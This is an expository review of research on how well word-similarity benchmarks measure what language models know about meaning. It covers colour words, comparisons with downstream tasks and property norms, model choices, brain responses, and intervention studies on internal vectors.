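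The researchers built their text-only vectors by counting neighbouring words in about 2.7 billion words of text. Their image vectors came from 100,000 pictures that players of an online game had labelled. For one kind of image vector, they grouped the pixels into 128 clusters of similar colours and recorded how often each cluster occurred in the pictures with a given label. Another kind recorded mostly the shape and texture of small areas. A third set of vectors recorded only which pictures each word had been used to label.

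The researchers also tested whether the vectors distinguish literal phrases such as *white towel* from figurative ones such as *white wine* and *green future*. The noun should be closer to the colour word in literal phrases than in figurative ones. The last column below gives the average gap in normalised cosine between 227 literal and 115 figurative phrases.

| Vectors | Correct colour first (of 52 nouns) | Median rank of correct colour | Gap, literal minus figurative |
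|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 2 words each side | 13 | 5 | 0.49 |
| Text, 20 words each side | 11 | 3 | 0.53 |
| Images, colour only | 27 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Images, shape and texture | 15 | 3 | 0.57 |
| Text (20 words) and colour | 27 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Text (20 words) and shape and texture | 17 | 2 | 0.73 |
| Image labels, no pixels | 37 | 1 | 0.29 |

The colour-only vectors gave the right colour for at least twice as many nouns as the text vectors, and adding text to them did not improve the results. The shape-and-texture vectors did much worse. They gave brown as the colour of pigs, perhaps because of where people photograph pigs, while the colour-only vectors gave pink.

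Yet the labels did better than the pixels. Players who saw a lawn had typed both *grass* and *green*, and for all but one of the 52 nouns, at least one picture was labelled with both the noun and its colour. So words can supply colour information when people write it down, but they seldom do in ordinary text because readers already know the usual colours of things.

The vectors ranked differently on the phrase test. Colour-only vectors did poorly, while text and shape vectors both did well. Combining text and shape vectors worked best, and their cosines were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.09), so they must rely on different information. Text vectors could separate literal from figurative uses of *black* and *green*, whose figurative uses belong to recognisable topics, race and ecology. Only image vectors could do so for *blue* and *red*, as in *blue shark* and *red meat*, and neither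 kind could for *white*.

Both experiments compare colour words with nouns. Neither tests whether the vector for *red* is closer to *orange* than to *green*, and neither includes later neural text models.

### Distances between colours

To test how colour words relate to one another, researchers need a measure of how different the colours look. CIELAB is a system of coordinates designed to provide one. The first coordinate, L, is lightness, the second, a, is the position between red and green, and the third, b, is the position between blue and yellow. Its designers arranged the space so that the distance between two points roughly matches the difference people see between the two colours. In its simplest form the distance is

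d = √(ΔL² + Δa² + Δb²)

where ΔL, Δa and Δb are the differences on the three coordinates.

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared text-only models with this space. They started from a study in which 51 people had each named 330 standard colour samples, known as Munsell chips. For each of the 18 most common colour terms, they averaged the CIELAB coordinates of the chips that people had given that name. They then turned a refined version of the distance between two terms into a similarity:

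similarity = e^(−0.001 d²)

Two colours at a distance of 10 have a similarity of 0.90, which falls to 0.08 at 50 and 0.002 at 80. Beyond a certain distance, all colours therefore count as about equally dissimilar, which follows an assumption from psychological research on categories.

The researchers obtained a vector for each colour term from the models in three ways, using the word alone, random web sentences, or 366 template sentences per term. Each template was reused for every colour, with only the colour word changed, as in "the [colour] skirt is there". The researchers then compared the similarity matrices, using Kendall's tau to measure the match over the 153 pairs of terms.

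With the colour words in sentences, the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA, a similar text-only model, scored between 0.23 and 0.26. FastText scored 0.23, and simple counts of neighbouring words scored between 0.11 and 0.17. A tau of 0.25 means that the model and CIELAB agree on which of two pairs of colours is more alike about five times in eight, compared with four in eight by guessing. The match is modest but not due to chance, since it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours among the terms. The highest score, 0.33, came from one layer of RoBERTa, another relative of BERT, given the word alone. The average over layers in that condition was near zero, so choosing the best layer probably exaggerates the result.

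Abdou and colleagues also trained a linear map from word vectors to CIELAB coordinates. For most models, it explained 0.70 to 0.78 more of the variation in the chips' coordinates than a control with shuffled coordinates. This is weaker evidence about the models than a tau of 0.25, even though the numbers are larger. The vector for each chip was a weighted average of the vectors of the names that people had given it, so chips with similar names already had similar vectors. A map could learn the average colour of each name even from 18 arbitrary word vectors, as long as they differed. This may be why simple word counts (0.70 to 0.72) did nearly as well as BERT (up to 0.76).

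Cool colours such as blue and green aligned worse with CIELAB than warm ones such as red, orange and yellow. Abdou and colleagues connect this with an earlier finding that speakers of many languages communicate warm colours more efficiently, perhaps because the things people need to point out are more often warm-coloured than their backgrounds. The linear map also tended to place chips less accurately when people disagreed about their names, but the correlation was weak (0.12 to 0.17).

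Colour terms that often occur in fixed phrases, such as *Red Army* and *Black Death*, aligned worse, while terms that describe many different nouns aligned better. How often a term appeared in statements such as "the banana is yellow" made no significant difference, although one might expect models to learn the most from them. Larger models did better, with the smallest version of BERT scoring 0.08 and the largest 0.24. In preliminary tests, VisualBERT and VideoBERT, which were trained on images or video as well as text, gave much the same results as the text-only models.

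### What people born blind know

Philosophers since at least Locke and Hume have held that someone born blind cannot gain a coherent knowledge of colour. Abdou and colleagues cite evidence against this from two studies, from 2018 and 2020, in which people blind from birth showed a striking understanding of which colours are similar and what colours objects have. They can't have learned this by looking, so much of it must come from language.

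This is good evidence that language can convey the arrangement of colours, but it doesn't show that written text is enough for a model. Blind people can ask sighted people questions and be told, for example, that orange lies between red and yellow. They also know what objects are for and why someone might care about the colour of a ripe fruit. A skip-gram model learns only from neighbouring words. The gap between a tau of 0.25 and a human understanding of colour may therefore come from the model or its text rather than from a lack of images.

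Results from much larger language models support this reading. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of colours from 0 to 1. The 14 colours came from a classic experiment in which each was a light of a single wavelength. The models received them as hex codes, which web pages use to specify amounts of red, green and blue, such as #FF0000 for pure red. GPT-4's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.89, and a map drawn from the ratings showed the colour wheel.

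GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, but Marjieh and colleagues conclude that better text training is the more likely cause of its success. Its advantage over the other models was about the same for colour (0.15) as for musical pitch (0.16), taste (0.16) and consonants (0.14), and pictures should not help much with the last three. The 0.89 is also weaker evidence because the human ratings were already published, so the models may have seen them in training, and because each prompt included three of them as examples. A hex code also gives the amounts of red, green and blue light, so a model can work out some similarities from the digits without knowing what *red* means, and the result is therefore more about colours than colour words.

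### The same model against different human measures

GPT-4 gives the clearest case of how the verdict changes with the human measure, because researchers have compared it with people in several ways.

Marjieh and colleagues also tested where people draw the boundaries between colour names. They showed the 330 chips to 103 English speakers and 51 Russian speakers, who chose one of 15 names for each. GPT-4 did the same task with hex codes. The researchers compared the two sets of names using the adjusted Rand index, which is based on how often two sets agree about whether a pair of chips shares a name. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance-level agreement.

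Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss (2024), in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color-Concept Associations*, had people rate how strongly they associated each of 71 colours with each of 70 concepts, from *banana* to *justice*. GPT-4 rated the same 4,970 pairs from the colours' hex codes. For each concept, the researchers correlated the two sets of ratings across the colours.

| Human measure | Statistic | GPT-4 and people | People and other people |
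|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of 14 colours | correlation | 0.89 | not reported |
| English names for 330 chips | adjusted Rand index | 0.59 | 0.73 to 0.75 |
| Russian names for 330 chips | adjusted Rand index | 0.54 | not reported |
| Associations of 70 concepts | average correlation | 0.67 | 0.93 |

The statistics are on different scales, so a 0.59 in one row can't be compared directly with a 0.67 in another. It is more useful to compare GPT-4's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another. On naming and associations, GPT-4 is clearly further from people than they are from one another, but someone who saw only the similarity ratings would conclude that its knowledge of colour was close to human.

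GPT-4 named 46 chips *turquoise*, compared with 15 for people. But it did reproduce a difference between the languages: Russian has separate everyday words for lighter blue (*goluboy*) and darker blue (*siniy*). GPT-4 used *goluboy* as the main name for 33 chips and *siniy* for 18, compared with 26 and 29 among Russian speakers. The chips' codes were identical in both languages, so the difference must come from language.

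The correlations also varied greatly between concepts, from 0.08 to 0.93. GPT-4 came close to the human ceiling for *lion* but fell well short for *boat*. It did better when people's associations were concentrated on a few colours, and in those cases a single typical colour is enough to get most of the ratings right.

### Naming colours in pictures

Models that take images can be tested on colour directly. Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, asked six image-and-text models with seven to nine billion parameters to name colour samples. On 111 samples of strong, typical colours, the models gave the same name as people 83% to 100% of the time. On the full set of 330 chips, which includes dull and in-between colours, agreement fell to between 64% and 83%. The human names for the full set came from two computational models of how people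 name colours, so errors in those models may explain some of the disagreement. The drop still suggests that tests on typical colours overstate how closely a model matches people.

The same researchers asked the models an open question about each of 957 colour samples 100 times. All the models used 21 colour terms in common, which made up 68% of their answers. GLM4.1V called a wide range of samples simply *blue*, while Qwen2.5 also used *light blue* and *dark blue* but was less consistent from one answer to the next. Differences in the language part of the model also changed the names, independently of how well the model processed the images. A wrong name for a colour sample can therefore come from the model's vocabulary rather than its vision.

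Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, showed CLIP 440,000 generated pictures of a coloured shape on a coloured background and had it choose among eleven colour names. When asked for the background colour, CLIP was right 81% of the time if both the shape and the background had a hue. If the shape had a hue but the background was white, grey or black, CLIP was right only 5% of the time and nearly always gave the colour of the shape instead. Arias and colleagues conclude that CLIP hardly treats white, grey and black as colours when another colour is present.

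In the Stroop test, a colour word appears in letters of a different colour, such as *green* in red letters, and the task is to name the colour of the letters. On a white background, CLIP gave the colour of the letters 17% of the time and the written word 81% of the time. Its image network had learned to read, so the pictures a model trains on may themselves teach it about colour words through writing.

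Wolfe and Caliskan found that the half of the same model that processes captions agreed well with human similarity ratings of words. A model can evidently match these ratings well and still name colours poorly.

Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, come closer to testing people's colour associations. They used a game board with 480 coloured cells and had 316 people choose the cell that best fitted each of 100 words. For each of 162 CLIP-type models, they took the cell whose image vector was closest to the word's vector as the model's choice. They counted a model as failing on a word if its cell fell outside the region that covers 95% of the human choices, assuming a normal distribution.

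The models did best on concrete things. For plants, one family of models failed 3% of the time, while people failed 13% of the time when the researchers scored each person against the rest. This doesn't make the models better than people at colour, because a model that always picks the most typical colour will fall inside the region more often than individuals with varied tastes. A model can exceed the agreement between single raters for the same reason.

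The models did much worse on words about feelings and popular culture. They also had a default, a blue cell that was their most common choice for *apple*, *toad* and *rage*, and that many of them also chose for meaningless strings of letters. People mostly chose red for *apple*. The models seem to have no colour association for such words, whereas their choice of green for *wheat* shows a wrong association.

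Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, argue that colour names overlap and that tests should allow for it. A colour on the border between red and brown can be partly both, but a list of names allows only one, and CIELAB has no names. As their reference, they used a model of colour naming fitted to a survey of 2,496 people. The model gives each colour a degree of membership in each of 86 categories, such as *dark red*. They compared it with eleven image networks, using the 330 chips drawn as shaded spheres.

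The eleven networks were hard to tell apart when compared only on whether they grouped the chips into the same categories as people. On degrees of membership, two networks that had learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures scored 0.67, while the best of the others scored 0.58. Controlling for CIELAB distance with a partial correlation widened the lead, to about 0.46 against 0.28. The result for one CLIP-type network fell to −0.03, so its match with human categories came entirely from the distances between colours. According to Igali and Shamoi, an earlier comparison of sixteen networks with human similarity ratings found that CLIP fitted best. The most human-like kind of network therefore depends on whether networks are compared with people on similarity or on category membership. The networks differ in training data and size as well as in training task, so the study can't show which of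 these matters.

### Do images help with colour words?

A model needs images to name the colour of a sample it can only see. In the studies above, whether images also improve the vector for *red* depends on which of two kinds of knowledge is tested.

There is reasonable evidence that images help link colour words to objects. Bruni and colleagues' colour vectors were far better than their text vectors at identifying the colours of things. In Bylinina's controlled experiment, starting some word vectors from images raised scores by two to three points on sentences such as "A cucumber is green". But in 2012, labels people wrote while looking at the pictures did better than the pixels themselves. Much of what images add here is information that writers leave out because it is obvious, and a text that stated it would do as well.

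There is little sign that training on images improves how models relate colour words to one another. The two visually trained models that Abdou and colleagues tried did no better than text-only ones, and GPT-4's improvement on colour was no larger than on taste or pitch. Neither result is strong, because the first was preliminary and the second compares models that differ in much more than images. The lists are also so short that a real gain could go unnoticed. If two models correlate at 0.8 with each other and each scores around 0.5, their scores must differ by about 0.15 on 55 pairs, or 0.09 on 153, for the Williams test to tell them apart. Dependence between pairs raises both figures.

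Good colour vision in a network doesn't guarantee better word vectors either. Networks trained to fill in missing parts of pictures had the most human-like colour categories, but in the experiments with small models trained from scratch, a network of this type was significantly worse at supporting word learning than one trained in another way. The details that preserve colour are apparently not the ones that help a model learn what most words mean.

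A better test would compare the colour-word vectors of two models trained on the same text, one also given captioned images and the other given the same images shuffled among the captions. It should use many more than eleven colour terms and judge significance by shuffling whole words, not pairs. It should also score both models against CIELAB distances, people's similarity ratings and naming boundaries, since a gain on only one of these would show which part of colour knowledge the images had supplied. Until someone runs such a test, the case of people born blind is the best reason to expect that images would only slightly improve how well models capture similarity between colour words.

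## Whether a high score predicts anything else

GPT-4 came close to people on colour similarity but fell well short of them on colour names and associations. Similarly, a model may order word pairs much as people do and still lack other kinds of word knowledge. Researchers have therefore compared word vectors with performance on language tasks, with the properties people list for objects and with a model's own choices between words. They have also compared ratings from language models with brain activity. A match could mean that rank agreement measures the knowledge contained in a model's vectors, or that it measures what the model uses when it produces an answer. Each kind of evidence bears differently on these two interpretations.

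### Language tasks

Chiu, Korhonen and Pyysalo (2016), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vectors Fails to Predict Extrinsic Performance*, trained nine sets of skip-gram vectors on 3.8 billion words, changing only the window, from 1 to 30 words on each side. They scored each set on word-pair benchmarks, then used it as input to a small neural network that labelled parts of speech, marked phrases, or found the names of people, places and organisations. The network could not adjust the vectors, so any difference in its results had to come from the vectors themselves.

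| Measure | Window of 1 | Window of 5 | Window of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | 0.344 | 0.314 | 0.271 |
| WordSim-353 | 0.621 | 0.673 | 0.698 |
| MEN | 0.671 | 0.704 | 0.724 |
| Parts of speech (accuracy) | 0.969 | 0.967 | 0.953 |
| Phrases (F-score) | 0.914 | 0.905 | 0.860 |
| Names (F-score) | 0.852 | 0.848 | 0.837 |

Chiu and colleagues ranked the nine sets by each measure and correlated the rankings. MEN's ranking correlated with those of the three tasks at between −0.83 and −0.98, so choosing vectors for these tasks by their MEN score would have been worse than choosing at random. SimLex-999 correlated with the tasks at 0.85 to 1.00. Of the other seven benchmarks, only MTurk-771 had positive correlations, of 0.27 to 0.37. (The paper's discussion names MTurk-287 by mistake.)

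One explanation is that a narrow context window captures a word's grammatical role and a wide one captures its topic, so benchmarks that rate associated words highly favour wide windows. Results on WordSim-353 fit this explanation. Widening the window raised scores from 0.54 to 0.65 on its relatedness pairs, but only from 0.75 to 0.78 on its similarity pairs.

The design is too narrow to support the paper's title. The nine sets of vectors differ only in window size, so each correlation mostly reflects whether a benchmark's scores rise or fall as the window widens. A correlation of 1.00 is therefore a single piece of evidence about window size rather than nine independent ones. The tasks also depend on grammar and names, which have little to do with whether *cup* is closer to *mug* than to *coffee*. The study shows almost nothing about verbs. Scores on the verb list YP-130 rose from 0.40 to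 0.48, against the trend on SimLex-999, but a difference of that size is unreliable with only 130 pairs. The study does support using the SimLex-999 score as a rough guide to how much information about grammatical role the vectors contain. It does not show whether the model that produced the vectors uses that information, because a separate network performed the tasks.

A more recent comparison was less favourable to SimLex-999. In *A New Pair of GloVes*, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) retrained GloVe on newer text and compared the results with the widely used 2014 vectors. They trained one new set on 11.9 billion tokens of Wikipedia and news, and the other on 220 billion tokens of Dolma, which includes web pages, Reddit posts and books. They then trained the same name-recognition system on each set of vectors, again without adjusting the vectors. The table shows results for 300-number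 vectors, with rank agreement for the benchmarks and F-scores out of 100 for name recognition.

| Test | 2014, Wikipedia and news | 2024, Wikipedia and news | 2024, Dolma |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | 0.371 | 0.338 | 0.270 |
| WordSim-353 | 0.544 | 0.486 | 0.470 |
| MEN | 0.737 | 0.690 | 0.651 |
| Names in the 2003 test | 90.60 | 90.72 | 90.05 |
| Names in a modernised version of that test | 84.25 | 84.06 | 85.14 |
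| Names in 2023 news from outside the US | 84.53 | 84.89 | 86.23 |
| Names in social media posts | 36.64 | 37.17 | 39.44 |

Carlson and colleagues call the old and new vectors comparable on similarity, but both new sets score lower on all three benchmarks. If the old and new vectors correlate at 0.8, the new Wikipedia set's drop gives a Williams t of about 6 on MEN but only 1.8 on SimLex-999. The Dolma set's drop on SimLex-999 is significant even at a correlation of 0.5. However, the Dolma vectors scored worst on every similarity benchmark but best on all three newer name tests.

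The new vectors cover hundreds of thousands of words missing from the old ones, such as *covid*. In one sentence, the system using the old vectors labelled *Bolsonaro* as a place, while the system using the new ones correctly labelled it as a person. Similarity benchmarks consist mostly of long-established words, so they don't measure this kind of improvement. A higher similarity score did not help with names in older text either. Going from 100 to 300 numbers per word raised the 2014 vectors' SimLex-999 score from 0.298 to 0.371, but left their score on the 2003 name test at 90.6.

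The similarity errors also had little to do with names. The ten SimLex-999 pairs on which the Dolma vectors differed most from human ratings were all opposites, such as *agree / argue*, that the vectors placed close together. The new Wikipedia vectors underrated the similarity of verbs with similar meanings, such as *replace / restore*, and did worse than the old ones on pairs of colour words in MEN, such as *blue / red*. The retraining is therefore evidence against treating the score as a measure of everything the vectors contain. The score depends on how the vectors arrange a few thousand common words, and a set with a lower score can be more useful.

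### Properties that people list for objects

A vector that captures what *cat* means should encode that cats have whiskers. Lucy and Gauthier (2017), in *Are distributional representations ready for the real world?*, tested this using properties that 123 people had listed for 638 objects. They kept the 597 objects that had one-word, unambiguous names and a vector in every set of vectors. For each property shared by at least five objects, they trained a classifier that multiplies the entries of an object's vector by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the object has the property. They scored each classifier by F1, which falls when the classifier misses objects that have the property or includes objects that don't.

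The classifiers did better on categories and functions, such as "is a boat", than on properties that people see, hear, touch or taste, such as "has whiskers". The 95% interval for the difference between the two medians was about 8 to 24 points for GloVe trained on web pages, 7 to 21 for word2vec, and −1 to 16 for GloVe trained on Wikipedia and news, so the last difference could be zero. GloVe and word2vec tended to fail on the same properties (a correlation of 0.83), although they use different methods and were trained on different texts. They may share these failures because text omits the properties. The failures may also reflect gaps in the lists, since people mention only the properties that come to mind.

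Lucy and Gauthier then tested whether missing properties go with errors in similarity. For each object, they took its cosines with all the other objects and correlated them with similarities computed from the listed properties. Objects with poorly predicted properties tended to have cosines that agreed less with the property-based similarities. The correlation was 0.33, which accounts for about 11% of the variation, and it remained significant after they controlled for word frequency and number of senses. The failures clustered by kind of object, with a median score of 61% for a group that included bread, jam and glue, 78% for weapons and 82% for books.

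This is the best support for treating similarity as a measure of what vectors contain, because objects in the wrong place tend to be objects whose properties are missing. The support is indirect, though, since the comparison used property lists rather than people's ratings of word pairs. In the small models that Zhuang and colleagues trained, property prediction and agreement on relatedness also improved together, but agreement on verb pairs did not improve with them.

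A classifier that detects a property in a model's internal vectors can't show that the model uses that property. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that take images and text, notes that trained classifiers often find features with no causal role in a model's output. It therefore adds a candidate direction to the model's internal vectors and checks whether the captions change.

### The model's own choices

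Linhardt and colleagues found that a small model's written answers can be far worse than its vectors suggest. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) studied this relation on a much larger scale in *From Associations to Activations*. They compared the internal vectors of eight instruction-tuned models with the same models' behaviour in word experiments.

Each model did two tasks with 5,000 common English nouns. In the forced-choice task, it was given a noun and 16 others and picked the two most related to it. The researchers repeated this 313 times per noun, until the noun had appeared with every other noun once. In the free-association task, the model gave five words it associated with the noun, and repeated this 126 times. The researchers then treated two nouns as similar if the model had given similar sets of answers for both nouns, with less weight on answers it gave for almost every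 noun. They correlated these similarities with the cosines between the model's internal vectors, after subtracting the average vector from each.

| Similarities compared with the model's internal ones | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Average of the other seven models' internal similarities | 0.74 |
| The model's own forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText vectors | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |
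| BERT vectors | 0.11 |

These figures are averages over all layers and four ways of obtaining a vector, so the best layers do better. The low figure for free association may be largely due to noisy measurement, because two nouns seldom share many answers when a model can answer with any word.

A model's forced choices match its internal arrangement of nouns only loosely. On average, one of a noun's five nearest neighbours by internal vector was also among its five nearest by the model's choices. For nouns held out from the fitting, the other models' vectors, together with fastText and BERT, explained 57% of the variation in a model's internal similarities. Adding the model's own choices raised this by only about two percentage points. Most of the arrangement is therefore common to all eight models, and a model's choices add little information about what is particular to it.

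The correlation also depends on how researchers obtain the vectors. Vectors averaged over 50 ordinary sentences, a method close to that of many benchmark studies, correlated with the forced choices at 0.35. Vectors taken from a prompt about the word itself correlated at 0.43 to 0.46. Benchmark studies may therefore not be scoring the vectors most closely tied to the model's choices.

This study gives some support to the idea that cosines reflect what a model uses, at least for common nouns and a task that forces comparisons. It tested no verbs, so that support doesn't extend to them. It also includes no human ratings, so a model's forced choices could match its vectors equally well whether its rank agreement with people was high or low. Schiekiera and colleagues point out that their evidence is correlational and recommend altering the internal vectors to see whether the choices change.

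### Brain responses

Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, tested how well word ratings from people and from language models predicted brain activity. One speaker retold eight stories in Mandarin while a scanner measured the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Twenty-two listeners then heard a recording of the stories in the same kind of scanner. Twenty other people and five language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated the 360 verbs and 406 nouns in the stories on ten properties, including perception, movement, emotion and animacy.

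The researchers predicted the speaker's brain activity from the ratings, then predicted the listeners' activity from that estimate. They counted only what the ratings explained beyond the sounds of speech. Every set of ratings did better than random ones, and the human ratings did not do significantly better than the models' (F = 1.26, p = 0.28). That doesn't establish that they are equal. The reported degrees of freedom, 5 and 126, match a test that treats each listener's six results as coming from six different people, which is less sensitive than comparing each listener's results directly.

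The totals were similar, but the patterns differed. Hong and colleagues trained a classifier on where and when the predictions succeeded, and it could tell the human ratings from every model's. The largest differences were in animacy, emotion and socialness. Yet the patterns from human and model ratings predicted the listeners' comprehension scores about equally well, explaining 34% to 38% of the variation, though this estimate is based on only 21 listeners.

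None of this directly validates rank agreement as a measure of knowledge or use, because the models gave written ratings of single words, nobody judged pairs, and the models' vectors weren't used. The study is still relevant to benchmarks by analogy: two models can have the same rank agreement with people but get quite different pairs right, just as two sets of ratings can predict brain activity equally well for different reasons.

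### Changing the vectors

Correlations can't show whether the model depends on the arrangement of vectors that the benchmark measures. Intervention studies test this by altering the vectors and observing what else changes.

In *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025) showed 40 people every possible triplet of 40 German nouns, 9,880 in all, and asked for the odd one out. They used the answers to compute how similar people find each pair of nouns. Agreement between these similarities and those from fixed vectors ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 across word2vec, fastText, GPT-2 and two versions of BERT. The researchers then fitted a regression to predict each word's vector from its concreteness rating, and subtracted the predicted vector from the real one. This removed any linear trace of concreteness that the regression could capture.

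Removing concreteness lowered agreement by 20.6% on average, and by 26% for word2vec, from 0.53 to about 0.39. Removing word frequency, word length or similarity of spelling never lowered it by more than 7.6%. The researchers tested the drops with the Williams test, which is appropriate, but the 780 pairs reuse the same 40 words, so the significance levels are too optimistic. They had also chosen some of the nouns for being very concrete or very abstract, which made concreteness more likely to matter. The result shows that part of a good score can come from a single broad distinction, but not how the models use that distinction, because nobody tested their behaviour.

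Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, observed behaviour. Their human data came from a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words on scales such as soft to hard. For each of 32 scales, they found a direction in the model's internal vectors by averaging the differences between ten pairs of opposites, such as *good* and *bad*. A word's position along the direction correlated with its human ratings at between 0.3 and more than 0.8, depending on the scale. They then changed a word's vector w while the model was reading it:

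w′ = w + 0.33 ‖w‖ f

Here f is a direction of length 1, for instance from ugly to beautiful. If g is the direction from hard to soft, also of length 1, the word's position along g becomes

w′ · g = w · g + 0.33 ‖w‖ cos(f, g)

Moving *piano* towards beautiful therefore also moves it towards soft, by an amount proportional to the cosine between the two directions. The model's answers to questions such as whether a piano is soft or hard also shifted roughly in proportion to the cosine. This is direct evidence that the model uses these directions, because it could have ignored the direction g when answering. The effects were much weaker in a model with 70 billion parameters than in one with three billion. Kozlowski and Boutyline did not measure agreement with people again after the change, so they leave open whether a better score would go with better answers.

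Cosines can change a great deal while a model's behaviour hardly changes. For example, GPT-2 and XLNet predict nearly the same words without the dominant dimensions that Timkey and van Schijndel found. To see how this can happen, suppose a layer represents two words as (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. Multiplying the second entry by 3 gives (3, 3) and (3, −3), which have a cosine of 0. If the next layer divides its weight on that entry by 3, the network's output is the same as before for every input.

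Networks can compute the same function with different similarity structures, and networks with similar structures can compute different functions. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyse this mathematically in two-layer linear networks and confirm it by simulation in non-linear ones. Networks that still work when noise disturbs their weights are an exception, because they must use representations specific to the task. It is unclear how far this exception covers large language models.

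*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) concludes that similar representations guarantee similar function, but this guarantee doesn't extend to rank agreement, which is based on cosines. The paper defines similarity by whether the representations allow the same reconstruction of the input. Multiplying one entry by 3 loses nothing needed for that, so the two versions of the network above would count as similar under its definition.

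*Representation biases* (2025) describes another way similarity can mislead. A small network learned two tasks, one depending on a simple feature of the input and the other on a complicated one. Both features mattered equally to the output, but the simple one accounted for most of the variation in the internal vectors, and therefore for most of the similarity between them. Concreteness may likewise account for most of the similarity between word vectors. If so, a model could score fairly well by separating *table* from *justice* while handling finer distinctions badly.

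The two kinds of intervention could be combined in one experiment. A researcher could remove concreteness, or the direction that separates synonyms from opposites, from a model's vectors while it runs, then score the altered vectors on SimVerb-3500 and prompt the model to rate the same verb pairs in writing. As a control, the researcher would repeat both steps after removing a random direction of the same size. If the score and the written ratings' agreement with human judgments both fell much further than in the control, this would be evidence that the benchmark measures something the model uses.

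### The case for the test

The test's most obvious advantage is that it is fast and needs few resources, as even Faruqui and colleagues accept, though they recommend against relying on it. Once people have rated a list, anyone can score a new set of vectors in seconds. Schiekiera and colleagues needed 12.5 million forced-choice trials to study eight models, and Hong and colleagues needed an hour of scanning per listener. Despite its known faults, the test is still useful for choosing which vectors to study with more demanding methods.

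Cosine similarity also needs no training, so a high score can't come from a classifier that learned the answer itself. Lucy and Gauthier's classifiers had hundreds of weights each and often only a handful of objects with the property, so they could easily have memorised the examples. Lucy and Gauthier had to add a penalty against this and choose its strength separately for every property. Using the benchmark to choose the best layer or prompt brings back some of this risk for the similarity test.

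Cosine's simplicity also makes a low score hard to interpret. It gives every entry of the vector the same weight, so it can miss information that a classifier would find. For example, adjusting one number raised GloVe's score on SimLex-999 by nearly ten points, although the adjustment only rescaled information that the vectors already contained. A fairly obtained high score is therefore better evidence that vectors contain something than a low score is that they lack it. This matters especially for verbs, where low scores are the main evidence of a weakness.

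The test's most distinctive advantage is that it can measure performance separately for each kind of word. GloVe's scores on the nouns, adjectives and verbs of SimLex-999 show that its vectors handle nouns better than verbs, which a part-of-speech accuracy of 0.97 or a name-recognition score of 90 does not show. Lists of word pairs can also show which change in training helped which words, as when adding adverbs to the training text helped verbs. For this purpose, the test doesn't have to predict performance on any other task, as long as it treats the models alike and includes enough pairs of each kind of word. The usual lists have enough pairs for nouns, barely enough for verbs and too few for colour words.
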